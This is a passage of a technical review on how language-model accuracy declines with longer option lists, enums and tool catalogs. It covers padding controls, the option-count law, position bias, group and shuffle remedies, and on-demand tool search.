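Adding options also lengthened the prompt, which in the full pool grew from an average of 285 tokens with four options to 3,084 with 100. To test whether the extra text caused the errors, Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant material. They used Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols and a meaningless list, and put each before or after the question.

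The padding made four-option prompts 1,900 to 2,900 tokens long, about the same as an unpadded hundred-option prompt from the easy pool (2,390). Lee and Son report that accuracy stayed largely stable. Their detailed figures are for 100 options, where padding lengthened the full-pool prompts to between 4,700 and 5,700 tokens. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points for the Gemini models and at most 4.7 for A.X 4.0. Going from 4 to 100 options added a similar amount of text but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 26 points.

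The published ranges imply that one form of padding raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's full-pool accuracy by about 13 points. Lee and Son classify the model as stable and don't explain the gain.

HyperCLOVA X Think was much more sensitive to padding. English padding lowered its easy-pool accuracy by up to 48 points, while the longer Korean version lowered it by at most 9. For this model, the content of the padding clearly affected accuracy more than its length did.

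Given the controls, text length is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. But padding is easier to handle than options, because a model can ignore a paragraph about astronomy, whereas it has to check every sentence on the list. The contrast between the two pools suggests that the strongest models can handle 100 checks if each one is easy.

### Five options against eleven

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares lists of 5 and 11 options on two kinds of problem. The tests, run in late 2024, used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemma 7B and two small Llama models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

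On 300 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o and both Llama models showed no significant loss with 11 options. GPT-3.5 lost 12 points and Gemma 22 when the answer was one of the listed numbers. On 300 deduction problems, where the answer follows from three stated facts, accuracy differed significantly for all five models and was usually higher with the shorter list.

A model can work out an arithmetic answer before it looks at the options, and then it only has to find that number on the list. This probably explains why the extra options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy so little. Gemma often failed to match its answer to the right option. With 11 options, its share of correct choices fell by 22 points, but the share of problems it reasoned through correctly fell by only 5.

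The last option was always "Something else". When that was the correct answer to the arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 chose it only 17% of the time with five options, and Gemma chose it 2% of the time. Both models often picked the number closest to their own result instead. An agent could make the same mistake with an enum that lacks the right value, as Chethan's agent did when the program kept an old list. GPT-4o chose "Something else" correctly 98% of the time.

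### Other tasks and newer models

All five models in Lee and Son's experiment are less capable than the current best, which may do better on the full pool. Newer studies use different tasks, and some find no decline. In *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models predict which of several training recipes will produce the best neural network. Four models answered questions with up to ten choices, and their accuracy closely followed a + (1 − a)/N, where N is the number of choices and a is the chance-normalized accuracy, which stayed about the same for each model.

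Ten options may be too few to reveal a problem, though. In Lee and Son's full pool, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's chance-normalized accuracy fell only from 0.984 to 0.962 between 4 and 10 options, and most of its loss came on longer lists. Accuracy also declined on several tasks in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which tests up to 640 candidates.

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found a formula for the decline in a small model called Laya. Laya is a decision model, meaning that it gives each listed option a probability and writes no text. Its task was to match messages, such as support tickets, to labels. The odds of a correct answer, A/(1 − A), followed

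odds with N options = odds with 2 options / (N − 1)ᶜ

with *c* between 0.68 and 0.88. If a model is right 95% of the time with two options and *c* is 0.8, its accuracy is 74% with 12 options and 61% with 24. Khan and colleagues fitted the formula to lists of up to six options, and it predicted accuracy at 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 points on average. It failed by 5 to 11 points on longer lists that mixed labels from five different sets.

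The formula also roughly fits the two Gemini models in Lee and Son's full pool. The models' results at 4 and 100 options give a *c* of about 0.75, and the resulting curves come within 1.5 percentage points of their measured accuracy at 10 options. For a list of 50 stations, the size of Chethan's hypothetical plant, the curve for Gemini 3 Pro Preview gives an accuracy of about 91%. That estimate applies only if the stations are as hard to tell apart as the sentences.

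Khan and colleagues also compared the correct label with each wrong one separately. The strength of the strongest wrong label predicted Laya's errors better than the number of wrong labels that beat the correct one. One very similar option can therefore cause more errors than several weaker ones.

### When the request names the value

A spelling question contains no clue to the answer, so the model has to judge every sentence. Requests to an agent usually include more information. If a user asks about work order WO-0147, the model only has to copy the value. If the user mentions "the bonding station on line 3", the model can look for the option that matches this description. The spelling task is closer to choosing the failure code that best fits an operator's vague note, because the model may have to weigh several plausible codes against each other.

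*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of 2 to 255 options with requests that name what the model should find. For the request "Saturn: moons?", the model has to choose the passage that gives the number of moons Saturn has. The wrong options include passages about the length of Saturn's day.

Jev, a commercial decision model, made no errors at any list size, but with only 150 questions per size, its true error rate could still be as high as 2%. Two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters were nearly perfect but took several seconds per request on the longest lists. Even with clear requests, a version with 0.8 billion parameters got worse as the list grew, and the accuracy of two versions of Laya fell to almost zero before the list reached 100 options.

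Jev also did well in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), where it chose a function from 2 to 64 candidates. Its accuracy changed by only 0.3 points when functions on unrelated topics were added, and none of its 29 wrong choices was an added function. But Rafe and Das (2026) report in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* that accuracy in the REFLEX study fell with more options on decisions about authorization and risk.

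Even options that Jev almost never chooses can affect a close decision. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival as the list grew. With 255 options, the odds shifted by a factor of about 2.7. A shift of that size against the correct label would turn a 60–40 lead into a 36–64 deficit but would not overturn a 90–10 lead.

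The number of options alone is a poor predictor of how hard a list is. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked 41 small open models to match user requests to listed intents. Average accuracy was 81% on a set of 7 intents and 47% on a set of 150, but only 30% on a set of 53 from a fantasy cricket game. Some of these errors may be labels that the models didn't copy exactly, which an enum would prevent.

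On another of the sets, which had 60 intents, the most common confusion for 21 of the 41 models was mistaking a request to play music for a question about music. An enum would not prevent this, because both labels are valid.

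## Choosing from up to 640 candidates

Lee and Son's spelling lists had at most 100 options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, published in September 2026, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Cincinnati used lists of up to 640. They also investigated why accuracy falls as a list grows and tested ways to prevent it.

### Accuracy from 5 to 640 candidates

The main tests used six public datasets with very different kinds of option:

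| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per option |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Pick the passage that fits a search query | 80 |
| HotpotQA | Pick the passage that helps answer a question requiring several facts | 90 |
| MIMIC | Pick the diagnosis for a hospital patient | 116 |
| arXiv | Classify a scientific paper | 9 |
| Amazon-3M | Place a product in a category | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a knowledge question | 11 |

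Each list had 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 numbered candidates. Exactly one was correct, and the model replied with a number. The researchers sampled 200 questions per dataset and tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the lists grew.

They then repeated the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions, extended MIMIC to 640 candidates, and added GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI.

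| Model | Task | 5 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | HotpotQA | 99.3% | 91.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 95.3% | 62.2% | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 88.0% | 28.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | MIMIC | 98.5% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

With 640 diagnoses to choose from, Qwen3-30B was right about 9% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B about 2%, and Phi-4-mini almost never. GPT-5.4 was right almost every time with five candidates but only half the time with 640. Part of that drop may come from the task, because a list of 640 diagnoses could include several that a doctor would defend.

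### The option-count law

The option-count law that Khan and colleagues published in November 2026 is the formula they found for Laya, a small decision model and not a general LLM, on lists of 2 to 35 options. In logarithmic form, it is

ln(A / (1 − A)) = a − c · ln(N − 1)

where A is the accuracy and N the number of options. With two options the last term is zero, so *a* is the model's starting level, and *c* is how fast accuracy falls from there. If extra options did no harm, *c* would be 0. If every distractor were equally tempting and the model gave each a fixed weight, *c* would be 1. The measured values of 0.68 to 0.88 suggest that a few distractors do most of the damage.

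On a set of 24 labels, a curve fitted to lists of up to six options predicted accuracy at 16 to 24 options with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. A simpler rule, in which each doubling of the list lowers accuracy by a fixed number of points, was off by 6.7. The value of *c* from support tickets also worked for staff requests. Given that value and only the two-option accuracy on staff requests, the law predicted the remaining accuracies to within 0.3 points for a fine-tuned version of Laya and 0.7 for the released one.

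The law overestimated accuracy on the mixed list. With all 35 labels, the fine-tuned version scored 54% against a predicted 69%, and the released version scored 42% against a predicted 50%. Accuracy also varied by question type, from 9% to 55% for the released version. A developer who merges several label sets into one long enum should therefore measure accuracy on the full list.

The law fits GPT-5.4's results on MIMIC well. Its accuracies at 5 and 160 candidates give a *c* of 0.80, and the resulting curve predicts 66% accuracy at 320 candidates and 53% at 640. The measured figures were 68% and 49%, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. The three open models on HotpotQA give values of *c* between 0.68 and 0.79, but two points per model are too few to test whether their accuracy follows the curve in between.

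With a *c* of 0.8, doubling a long list cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 43%, so a model that is right 95% of the time with 50 options would be right about 92% of the time with 100.

Phi-4-mini on MIMIC is an exception. Its accuracy fell from 85% with 5 candidates to 9% with 160, which gives a *c* of 1.1. Competition from equally tempting distractors would cause a slower drop, so something else probably contributed.

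### The score of the correct answer

To see how the choice changed inside the models, the researchers calculated a score for each candidate, the logarithm of the probability that the model writes that candidate's number. They then measured the margin:

margin = score of the correct answer − score of the best distractor

On HotpotQA, when the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, the average margin, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. A negative margin means the best distractor scored higher than the correct answer.

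The margin shrank mainly because the correct answer's score fell, while the best distractor's score stayed fairly steady. The researchers attribute the smaller margin to the models' lower confidence in the correct answer rather than to stronger distractors.

The scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because the candidates' probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a weight of 90 and the distractors a total weight of 10, including 8 for the strongest. The correct answer then has a probability of 90%, and the strongest distractor has 8%. If a longer list raises the distractors' total weight to 110 and the strongest distractor's weight to 12, those probabilities fall to 45% and 6%. The correct answer's score halves and the strongest distractor's score changes little, even though the model gives the correct answer the same weight as before.

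Tracking the odds between the correct answer and one fixed distractor avoids this problem. When Khan and colleagues did this with Laya, the odds moved in favor of the correct answer as they added options, but accuracy still fell because each new option was another chance to make a mistake. With Jev, the commercial decision model, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports that adding labels from unrelated subjects moved the odds against the correct label, by a factor of about 1.4 on average at 255 options. Adding options can therefore reduce a model's confidence in the correct answer, but a shrinking margin alone doesn't establish that it has.

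### Early candidates are hard to displace

The position of the correct answer mattered more and more as the lists grew. The researchers divided the lists of 160 diagnoses into fifths and counted where each model's answers fell:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
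| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

About 20% of the correct answers were in each fifth of the list. Llama-3.1-8B chose a candidate from the last fifth only 1% of the time, so it can have found at most one in twenty of the correct answers there. Applying the same reasoning to every fifth gives a maximum overall accuracy of 39%, however well the model understood the medicine. The maximum is 49% for Phi-4-mini and 76% for Qwen3-30B.

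To check whether the models preferred low numbers, the researchers reversed the numbering so that early candidates had high numbers. The models still favored the start of the list.

Another experiment inserted the correct answer at different places in a HotpotQA list of about 80 passages:

1. The researchers left the correct passage out and recorded which distractor the model scored highest.
2. They inserted the correct passage at a chosen position and kept the distractors in the same order.
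3. They checked whether the model still chose the original distractor.
4. They repeated this with the correct passage at other positions.

The later the correct passage came, the lower its probability was and the more often Llama-3.1-8B kept its original choice. Other models showed the same trend, although some stronger ones recovered slightly when the correct answer was near the end.

The researchers describe this as an early preference that later candidates rarely overturn. But the models read the whole list before answering, and a general preference for early positions would produce the same result. Either way, a station at the bottom of a long enum is at a disadvantage.

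Even the order of options that a model has almost ruled out can affect its answer. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, gave Qwen3-8B lists of 20 options. Shuffling only the three leading options changed 14.0% of its answers, and shuffling only the other 17 changed 15.3%. Shuffling changed more answers on longer lists. On banking requests, it changed 4.7% with two options and 17.0% with 20.

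Jev's accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 4 points between 2 and 255 options, but the correct label and its strongest rival were always the first two options. The test therefore could not show whether accuracy falls when the correct label appears late in the list, and the longer lists added only weaker distractors.

### How much the length of the prompt matters

A longer list also makes the prompt longer. To test the effect of prompt length separately, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text by repeating a neutral paragraph. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the lengths they tried.

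| Model | HotpotQA, no added text | Average change | MIMIC, no added text | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.0% | +6.43 | 35.0% | −3.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | +1.07 | 56.0% | −6.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.0% | −0.43 | 80.0% | −2.50 |

Adding filler had little effect on HotpotQA results, except that it helped Phi-4-mini for unclear reasons. On MIMIC, all three models lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.5 points with 235 extra tokens and 8.5 points with either 1,880 or 7,520, so the loss did not grow steadily with length.

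These losses are much smaller than the declines on long lists, but the test does not cover the full range of prompt lengths. Going from 5 to 160 candidates adds about 14,000 tokens on HotpotQA and 18,000 on MIMIC, roughly twice as many as the longest filler. At 640 candidates, the diagnoses alone would take about 75,000 tokens.

In longer prompts, irrelevant text alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded knowledge questions to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the whole question exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was only blank space. GPT-4o was much less sensitive, losing at most 8.5 points across four tasks with blank filler.

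Du and colleagues put the filler between the information and the question. An agent's context can look similar, with the tool descriptions at the start and thousands of tokens of tool results before the next choice. Moving the information to just before the question did not prevent the loss of accuracy, but shortening the prompt helped. The model first recited the relevant information, then answered from a new prompt containing only that information and the question. An agent's program could do the same by having the model list the few stations that fit a request and then choose among them in a new prompt.

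### Why step-by-step reasoning did not stop the decline

*Overwhelmed by Choice* also tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B chose more accurately when asked to reason before answering, criticize their first answer, follow worked examples, or compare candidates two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell with every method as the list grew.

Step-by-step reasoning did little to preserve the margin or to reduce the preference for early candidates. It doesn't shorten or reorder the list. Both models are small, and models trained to reason at length may check a list more systematically.

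Comparing two candidates at a time makes each decision easier, but it can require many decisions. If the correct candidate had to beat 159 others separately, with a 99% chance each time, it would beat them all only about 20% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁹). In Laya, Khan and colleagues found that the share of questions on which the correct label beat every rival separately was within 4.7 percentage points of the accuracy on the full list.

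### Selection in small groups

One remedy that did help is a knockout tournament. The program splits the candidates into groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats the process with the winners until one remains, so the model never has to choose from a long list.

The other remedy is to show the model the full list several times, in a different random order each time. If the model doesn't choose the same candidate every time, the program asks it to compare only the ones it chose. This is often called voting, but a candidate chosen in most of the shuffles can still lose the final comparison.

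Both remedies gained roughly 20 points at 160 candidates on HotpotQA and MIMIC, according to the paper's main results. A more detailed comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA gives a smaller gain for groups:

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 seconds |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.7 seconds |

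The 42 calls match groups of five, which need 32 + 7 + 2 + 1 calls. Groups of 20 would need only 8 + 1 = 9, and the researchers found that groups of 10 or 20 were generally more accurate than smaller ones. The table therefore probably understates how accurate group selection can be and overstates how many calls it needs.

The number of calls is also a poor guide to token use. With groups of five, the model reads 201 candidates in total, or about 18,000 tokens on HotpotQA. Five shuffles of the full list take 72,000. But every call repeats the text outside the list, which is about 3,400 tokens in one version of the MIMIC prompts. In that version, groups of five would use about 155,000 tokens and shuffling about 68,000. Without caching, very small groups are therefore a poor choice for an agent with a long conversation.

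A group can also eliminate the correct answer, and later rounds can't bring it back. This became more common as the lists grew. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a decision model that reduces this risk by letting two candidates from each group advance. It splits 41 options into three groups and sends six to the final, so it needs four calls. The paper does not measure how accurate these tournaments are.

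### Shuffled orders

Shuffling keeps every candidate available until the final comparison. Its accuracy is

A = P₁ + P₂ × F

where P₁ is the share of questions on which every shuffle produces the correct answer, P₂ the share on which the correct answer is one of several winners, and F the model's accuracy in the final comparison of those winners. As the lists grew, the correct answer more often had to compete in a final, so the result depended more on F. Adding further shuffles did not reliably help on the longest lists.

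The evidence for this remedy is inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the shuffling test with five random seeds, using the same dataset, model and list size, average accuracy was 54.4%, which is 22 points below the figure in the table and slightly worse than using one list. The size of the gain from shuffling is uncertain until they explain the difference.

Changing the order of the options improves accuracy much less on shorter lists. Huang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-8B's and Gemma 4 12B's answers over every rotation of 20 options, which raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.5%. Their method, Runoff, first scores each option separately, then keeps the few most likely and compares those in every rotation. It reached 73.8%, and shuffling the original list never changed its answers.

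If Runoff keeps m of N options, the model reads N + m² options, compared with N² for averaging over every rotation. With 20 options and four finalists, it reads 36 options instead of 400. The first stage is again the weak point. On harder reasoning questions, its shortlist more often left out the correct answer, and Runoff was less accurate than averaging.

Khan and colleagues found no clear benefit in Laya from averaging over different option orders or from using shortlists. Averaging over up to ten orders gained at most 2.2 points on lists of 12 or 24 options, and shortlists gained at most 2.6. Both gains could be due to chance. Shuffling can only fix errors caused by the order of the options, and those seem to be less common on short lists.

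### Groups in the search for materials

Group selection has also had mixed results on long lists. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026), models chose which material to test next, receiving the measured value after each choice, until they found the best material. The table shows the average number of choices needed with one long list and with groups of 20. Lower numbers are better.

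| Property (number of candidates) | Gemma 4 31B, one list | Gemma 4 31B, groups | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one list | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr rotation (921) | 31 | 13 | 111 | 17 |
| Coercivity (921) | 210 | 390 | 236 | 242 |
| Steel strength (312) | 44 | 78 | 88 | 33 |
| Electrostrain (81) | 14 | 15 | 14 | 12 |

Splitting the candidates into groups helped DeepSeek on three of the four tasks. When the steels were in a single list, it chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions, and small groups gave the later candidates a better chance. Gemma already used more of the list, and grouping made its search much slower on two tasks.

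In these searches, unlike in choosing a station code, no one can tell which candidate is correct until someone measures it. A model may also need to see the whole range of materials to decide which test would be most informative. Group selection suits requests where the model can recognize the right answer without seeing every alternative.

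## More tools and longer tool descriptions

A model has to choose a tool before it can choose a station from an enum. Chethan's assistant had only twelve tools, but an agent that connects to several company systems can have hundreds, each with its own description and schema. The model can pick the wrong tool, or pick the right tool and fill in a wrong value. Several of the main studies of long tool lists mark the whole call as right or wrong, so their scores don't separate the two errors.

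### From 49 tools to 741

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) used 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. For each request, it added randomly chosen tools to the one needed until the list reached a set length. The lists ranged from about 8,000 tokens (49 tools) to 120,000 tokens (741 tools). The study also varied the position of the right tool in the list. A call counted as correct only if the tool, the parameter values and the format were all right.

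Reported accuracy fell by 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. The table shows the best and worst accuracy of seven of the models on the simplest requests, across all list lengths and positions.

| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 22% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 2% |
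| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% |

The range is so wide mainly because the models differ. All seven did about equally well under the best conditions, so their scores on short lists did not predict their scores on long ones. The published range leaves out Mistral Large, but it is hard to reproduce even without that model, because the remaining losses in the paper's main table run from 10.6 to 89.3.

Accuracy was lowest when the list was long and the right tool was in an unfavorable position. With 741 tools, BitAgent-8B's accuracy on these requests ranged from 12% to 57%, depending on the right tool's position. BitAgent-8B, ToolACE-8B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to do better when the right tool came late in the list, while the weaker models in the option-list experiments favored early options, so developers can't assume that the top of the list is the safest place for an important tool.

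Many of the failures had little to do with choosing between tools. The typical mistake on short lists was a wrong parameter value, while on long lists the weaker models often stopped writing valid calls. When Mistral Large was asked for the area of a triangle, it worked out the correct answer, 25, but this counted as a failure because it hadn't called a tool. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote more than 3,000 tokens of repeated subtraction.

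### Why some models hold steady

Small models can lose accuracy on much shorter lists. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of tool list on BFCL and another benchmark: only the tools that each request needed, the original list (usually fewer than 10 tools), and the original list padded to 20 with random tools. The figures are averages over the two benchmarks.

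| Model | Only the right tools | Original list | 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.4% | 55.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3% | 59.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6% | 68.4% | 63.9% |

The first column helps separate the two kinds of error. A model that is given only the right tools can't pick an irrelevant one, so nearly all its failures must be wrong values, badly formed calls or missing calls. With only the right tools, the 7B model failed on 26% of requests. A list of 20 tools raised its failure rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the 1.5B model.

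In *ToolDreamer* (Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 made correct calls at a fairly steady rate as the list grew from 10 to 128 tools, and so did Qwen3 from 10 to 50. The tests stopped there because Qwen3 ran out of context and the provider allowed GPT-4.1 no more than 128 tools.

List length and model strength probably explain this result more than the random choice of distractors does. Sengupta and colleagues did pick their distractors at random, and a model is unlikely to confuse a currency converter with a tool that reads calendars. But Kate and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also added random tools, and both groups found large losses, so random distractors can't be the whole explanation. In *LongFuncEval*, the clearest losses came at 417 tools and above, far beyond the range in *ToolDreamer*, and the sharp drop at 20 tools was in very small models.

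None of the three studies compared random and similar distractors on lists of the same length, which would settle the question. Indirect evidence suggests, however, that similar distractors make choosing much harder. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) pooled 370 BFCL functions and used a search program to pick the five that best matched each request. When the right tool was among the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 87.1% of the time. When the search program had ranked another tool above the right one, accuracy fell to 60.9%, although this figure comes from only 23 requests. GPT-4o, an older model, had reached 94% on lists of at least 49 random tools, even though that score also required correct parameter values.

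Some of Claude's errors may not be real errors. For example, the pool includes both calc_area_triangle and calculate_triangle_area, and either might have worked. A company that connects tools from several suppliers is likely to have similar near-duplicates.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured tool choice without parameter values. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, Qwen3.6-Plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. Fitting the option-count law to these two points gives a *c* of about 0.32, less than half the values for Laya or for GPT-5.4 on diagnoses. Accuracy therefore fell far more slowly with extra tools than with extra diagnoses.

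### Requests that end without a call

Li and colleagues run a service at Alibaba Cloud that connects agents to the company's tools. As they gave a model more of these tools, it chose the wrong tool and wrote malformed calls more often. The share of requests on which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

A missing call is particularly hard for an agent to recover from, because the run ends before the agent has looked anything up and there is no failed query to correct. A high call limit doesn't help. A program could require at least one call on requests that clearly need data, but the model might then pick a tool only because one is required.

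Long tool lists also use many tokens and slow the model down. With 120 tools for managing cloud networks, the definitions took up more than 166,000 tokens on two Qwen models, and Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to produce a call. With 180 tools, it took over 200 seconds. Even with 120 tools, three rounds of calls would take over five minutes before the model began to write its answer.

These definitions are about 1,400 tokens each, versus about 160 in *LongFuncEval*, so 120 cloud tools use more context than 741 BFCL functions. Tokenizers account for some of the difference, since other models needed only about 56,000 tokens for the same 120 tools. Still, a rule of thumb such as "no more than 100 tools" is of little use without the length of the definitions. By Li and colleagues' count, 125 of the cloud tools would fill the context window of Claude Opus 4.5, and 774 would fill that of Gemini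 3 Flash. Alibaba's security service alone has 921 tools.

### Parameter names, descriptions and order

When several tools could do the same job, small details in their definitions can determine which one the model calls. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the definitions of 367,174 public tools. They found 169 tools named send_email, with 78 different sets of parameters.

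They then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tasks such as sending an email or placing an order. In each trial, the model saw two, three or five tools that could all handle the request and that differed in one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. No choice was wrong, so the results measure preference and not accuracy. To separate the effect of a definition from the effect of its place in the list, they fitted this formula:

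P(tool *i*) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has the more common version of the name or schema, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. β measures how strongly the model favors that version, and γᵢ measures how strongly it favors position *i*. The version changes the odds by a factor of *e*^β. With three tools, the median β among schema changes whose effects were distinguishable from zero was 3.82, which multiplies the odds by about 46. For server names, it was 1.48, a factor of 4.4.

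Parameter names affected which tool the models chose. When the recipient field in one of two email tools was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was named `receiver`, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, while the request contained an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop, so a developer who can't rename a parameter may be able to fix the problem by adding a description of the parameter.

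A factory might run into this with station_id. If a second tool had a parameter called station, the model might choose that tool for a request about "the bonding station" even if the tool with station_id were the better choice.

Models also tended to choose separate fields over combined ones, such as owner and repo instead of a single repository field. When the user gave the repository as one path, this tendency weakened in all five models, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the single field.

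Models tended to choose tools with fuller descriptions. Of the 30 estimates of the effect of descriptions, 21 were distinguishable from zero, and all 21 favored the version that explained the parameters or return values. Tool names seldom made a difference, and when the models had no strong reason to prefer either tool, they mostly chose the first. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, each of the five models chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

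These preferences can lead to errors when only one tool fits. In one test, both tools could send an email, but only one could CC someone. When the request asked for a CC, all five models chose the right tool every time, even when it was second in the list. But when that tool also used the parameter name recipient_id, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and a model that compared the schemas step by step might do better. Each trial also had at most five candidates, so the study can't show how these preferences change on a list of hundreds.

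### Longer text and parameter values

Longer definitions can also help models fill in parameters more accurately. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, recommends adding one to five sample calls to tools with complicated parameters. For example, a schema can require a date, but a sample call shows whether the tool expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%.

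Every addition also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy, as Du and colleagues found with blank filler. But in the padding tests, filler usually lowered accuracy less than extra options did, so a few sentences that explain a parameter are probably worth adding. Long definitions for tools that the agent rarely uses are harder to justify.

A long conversation can also lead a model to fill in a parameter incorrectly, even if the tool list is short. In a separate test, Kate and colleagues had models make calls that depended on a detail from much earlier in the conversation, such as a request for the weather at an office whose location had been mentioned at the start. When the detail was in an earlier tool result, lengthening the conversation from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens reduced ToolACE-8B's accuracy from 91% to 29%, and that of Granite-3.1-8B, a small IBM model, from 82%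 to 4%.

The form of the detail mattered as well as its distance. When the user had stated the detail in ordinary prose, Llama-3.1-70B made 96% to 99% of the calls correctly at every conversation length. When the detail was in a tool result, it made 38% correctly in the shortest conversations and 19% in the longest. Agents that keep every tool result in the context, including Anthropic's, depend on recalling details from those results.

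A long tool result also reduced accuracy on its own. When Kate and colleagues extended a single result from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about it fell from 69% to 64%, and Mistral Large's fell from 72% to 6%. All of these models are well behind the current best, and GPT-4o's small loss suggests that stronger models handle long results better. For weaker models, shortening tool results may improve the accuracy of parameter values more than removing tools would.

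### Loading tools on demand

Instead of showing the model every tool, a program can let it search for the ones it needs. In Anthropic's version, the process works like this:

1. The developer supplies all the definitions but marks most of them for later loading.
2. The model starts with a search tool and a few tools that it uses often.
3. When it needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions in the catalog.
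4. The program adds the full definitions of the best matches, usually three to five, to the context.
5. The model calls one of them as usual.

In Anthropic's example, an agent with more than 50 tools starts with about 77,000 tokens of context before any work begins. Search reduces this to 8,700. If the agent makes four sequential tool calls and then answers, the model processes the full starting context five times, for a total of 385,000 tokens. With search, the run needs a sixth model call but processes at most 52,200 tokens of starting context, before any caching discount.

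Search also improved accuracy in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries. Claude Opus 4 went from 49% to 74%, and the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 had less room to improve because it was already much more accurate with the full list. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools or tasks, so these results can't be compared directly with those from *LongFuncEval*.

Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, says Claude's tool choice gets worse at 30 to 50 tools. GPT-4.1, by contrast, was still stable at 128 tools with random distractors. Similar tools may explain the difference, since Anthropic's examples of common mistakes include confusing notification-send-user with notification-send-channel. GitHub's *tool search*, a guide to its command-line coding agent, also warns that tool choice suffers with several dozen tools.

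In the Alibaba Cloud service, the savings depend on the length of the shortlist. The baseline agent sees 372 tools at once, while the other agents search a catalog of more than 1,000. All use the same Qwen model.

| Tools shown | Average time to a tool call | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 55.7 seconds | 505,900 |
| 60 | 14.4 seconds | 79,800 |
| 30 | 8.3 seconds | 39,500 |
| 15 | 6.2 seconds | 21,200 |

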